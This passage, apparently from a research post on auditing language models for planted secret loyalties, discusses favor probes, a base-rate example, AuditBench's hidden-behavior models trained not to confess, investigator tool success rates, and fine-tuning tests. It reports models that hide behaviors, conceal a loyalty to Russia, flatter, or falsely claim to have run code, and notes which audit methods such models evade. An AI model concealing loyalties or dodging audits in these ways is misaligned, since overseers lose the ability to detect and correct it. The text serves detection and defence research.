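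The same post recommends combining methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, because agreement between them is the closest substitute for knowing the truth. The favor probe and the decision signal both rely on activations, so a single trace of fine-tuning could distort both. The stake slope comes from the model's choices, so its agreement with either of the other two results should count for more than agreement between the probe and the signal.

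### Two dangerous misreadings

A positive result from a favor probe is evidence of something like bias, which may not involve tampering, but it doesn't establish that the favored entity is the model's principal. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish a systematic political bias from a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for an attacker across many situations. They consider bias the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

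Confusing favorable beliefs about an entity with a disposition to serve it could be expensive. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, developers discover that a widely used coding agent has been inserting security flaws, and companies and government agencies rewrite years of software. That might be sensible if the agent were working for a hostile state, but it would be excessive for a model that merely overrates a supplier, where better information and a check on its purchasing advice might be enough.

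Favorable beliefs are also a poor way to rank suspects. Models probably hold them about many respected companies and charities, which would therefore rank near the top. The real principal could be a hostile government that ranks near the bottom because of its bad reputation.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model isn't disposed to serve an entity because the probe found no favorable beliefs about it, but that result is very weak evidence about whom the model serves. A model could promote a firm while having a low opinion of it, and it would pass this test. Anyone deliberately installing a loyalty has some reason to aim for this combination, because a high opinion of the entity is one more thing an auditor could find.

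### A base-rate example

How much a positive result means depends on how common each state is. In an invented example, an auditor examines 100 cases, each pairing a model with an entity it might favor. The model serves the entity in one case, merely has a favorable belief about it in 10, and is neutral in 89. A favor probe flags 90 percent of serving cases, 80 percent of merely favorable ones and 5 percent of neutral ones.

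The auditor then gives the flagged models credible news that reverses the favorable belief and checks whether they still choose what helps the entity. Seventy percent of the serving models do, compared with 10 percent of the merely favorable models and 2 percent of the neutral ones. The table shows the expected number of cases left at each stage.

| Stage | Serving | Merely favorable | Neutral | Share serving |
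|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1 | 10 | 89 | 1% |
| Flagged by the favor probe | 0.90 | 8.00 | 4.45 | 6.7% |
| Still helps after the news | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 41% |

The share after the favor probe is

0.90 / (0.90 + 8.00 + 4.45) ≈ 0.067.

So although the probe catches 90 percent of serving models, about 14 in 15 of the cases it flags involve no service. Most of them are models that merely like the entity. The second test raises the share to

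0.63 / (0.63 + 0.80 + 0.09) ≈ 0.41,

which is a good reason to keep investigating but still makes service less likely than not. A third independent test that serving models were ten times as likely to pass as the others would raise it to about 88 percent.

These figures are valid only if the two tests err independently within each group. Among merely favorable models, for instance, those that the probe flags must be no more likely to keep helping after the news than those it doesn't flag. This may well be false, because a deeply trained belief is probably both easier for a probe to detect and harder for a news report to reverse, so both tests would tend to misclassify the same models.

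Trained habits are a bigger problem. A model with only a habit of praising the entity would belong to the neutral group, but training on praise could shift its probe score, and it would keep praising the entity after the news. If one of the 89 neutral models had a habit that always caused false positives on both tests, the final share would fall from 41 to 25 percent. An auditor can guard against this by adding a case where criticism or silence helps the entity.

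The share of cases that involve service before any testing matters even more, and nobody knows it. If 1 case in 1,000 involved service and 100 in 1,000 still involved only favorable beliefs, only about 7 percent of the cases that passed both tests would involve service. An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion, such as evidence that somebody tampered with the training data, can start from a much higher share.

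The example also assumes that a serving model usually has a high opinion of its principal. If the one serving model had no such opinion, the probe would presumably flag it as rarely as it flags neutral models, about 5 percent of the time. Running the two tests in sequence would then catch it 3.5 percent of the time instead of 63. Giving the second test to all 100 cases would catch it 70 percent of the time, but the test would have to be run 100 times instead of about 13, and only a fifth of the positive results would be correct.

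### What AuditBench found

To replace the invented rates with real ones, an auditor would need models with known traits. The largest public collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation.

The researchers installed each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from conversation transcripts, 3,000 that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations that uncovered the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers without confessions or by doing that and also penalizing answers that confessed. Each behavior therefore had four models, one for each combination of methods.

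An investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if another model judged that any guess captured the hidden behavior. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations (ordinary chat alone, and chat with one of 12 additional tools), running each 16 times on every model. The table gives some of the results.

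| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of these techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer. With scaffolding, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for a given technique, runs them all and returns the answers together.

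The techniques were also available without scaffolding, so the improvement must have come largely from the number and variety of prompts. Investigators made poor use of the plain versions. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. When they had prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway.

Some tools created false leads. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the researchers wasted time investigating those faults. Lamerton and Roger had a similar problem when their small model without loyalty training gave answers that looked loyal.

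Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on transcripts. Their training data contained thousands of descriptions of their own behavior, so asking them to continue a document was a good way to elicit those descriptions. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on these models, even after the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models also confessed more often before any training against confession, on about 51 percent of test prompts compared with 9 percent for transcript-trained models.

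On transcript-trained models with the stronger training against confession, none of the 12 tools improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine did worse. This matters for secret loyalties because someone can install one through demonstrations without ever writing a description of it that the model could later repeat.

### The secret loyalty in AuditBench

One of the 14 behaviors, called Secret Loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviors that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out, so an investigator may have no chance to identify it. They also used it as one of six behaviors for developing their tools, so any success those tools had with it may overstate how well they would do on a new loyalty.

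The model loyal to Russia may also show its loyalty only faintly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) selected AuditBench models based on how clearly they showed their behavior compared with the original model. It kept seven of the smaller versions, which were built on Qwen3 14B, and the model loyal to Russia was not among them. An auditor who found nothing in such a model might have been right that it rarely acted on its loyalty.

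Investigators did much better with another behavior that resembles favoritism. Four of the models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Investigators rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when scaffolded user sampling had the models write users' messages, the models invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigators then posed as such users, compared the feedback with what other users got, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

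### What the scores leave out

AuditBench does not measure whether an investigator can tell liking an entity from serving it. The judge counts a guess as correct if it strongly implies the behavior, so "favors Russia in policy discussions" should be enough. The investigator does not have to say whether the model admires Russia, is trying to advance its interests or has learned a few pro-Russian arguments. The researchers confirmed that the models behaved as intended, but any of these three states could produce that behavior, and they did not establish which one the training installed.

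The scores also provide little information about false alarms. Every model has a planted behavior, the investigator is told this, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. AuditBench can therefore help estimate something like the 90 percent in the base-rate example, but not the 80 or the 5 percent, which made most of the flagged cases false alarms.

A high score may partly reflect how openly a model talks about its trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in medical decisions. It reports that audits without access to activations succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A secretly loyal model that did not state its reasons could be much harder to catch than these averages suggest.

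The probes and ablations in the earlier sections are still worth using despite AuditBench's low scores for tools that use activations. Those tests start with a named suspect and controls, while the AuditBench investigators had to work out what to look for. Activations helped suggest a suspect in models that opposed AI regulation. On one of these models, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. When it could also see which features were active inside the model, it noticed several about government and regulation, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16.

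To test for a behavior that prompts don't reveal, Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model on blatant examples of it, but let the training change only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behavior should still learn to show it openly, while other models should struggle. One Qwen model was known to falsely claim, in rare circumstances, that it had run code. When the examples showed this behavior, changing 5 percent of the trainable parameters produced 64 percent of the effect of changing them all. It produced none of the effect when the examples showed angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in that model.

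An auditor could try this with two sets of examples, one in which an assistant praises the company and one in which it helps the company by criticizing it or keeping quiet. A model that serves the company should learn the second set unusually easily. Kane and colleagues did not test this. In their AuditBench results, the method worked even with examples that were only related to the hidden behavior, such as calls for rapid AI deployment for a model that opposed AI regulation. A model that merely admires the company might therefore learn both sets quickly, and the test might not distinguish it from one that serves the company.
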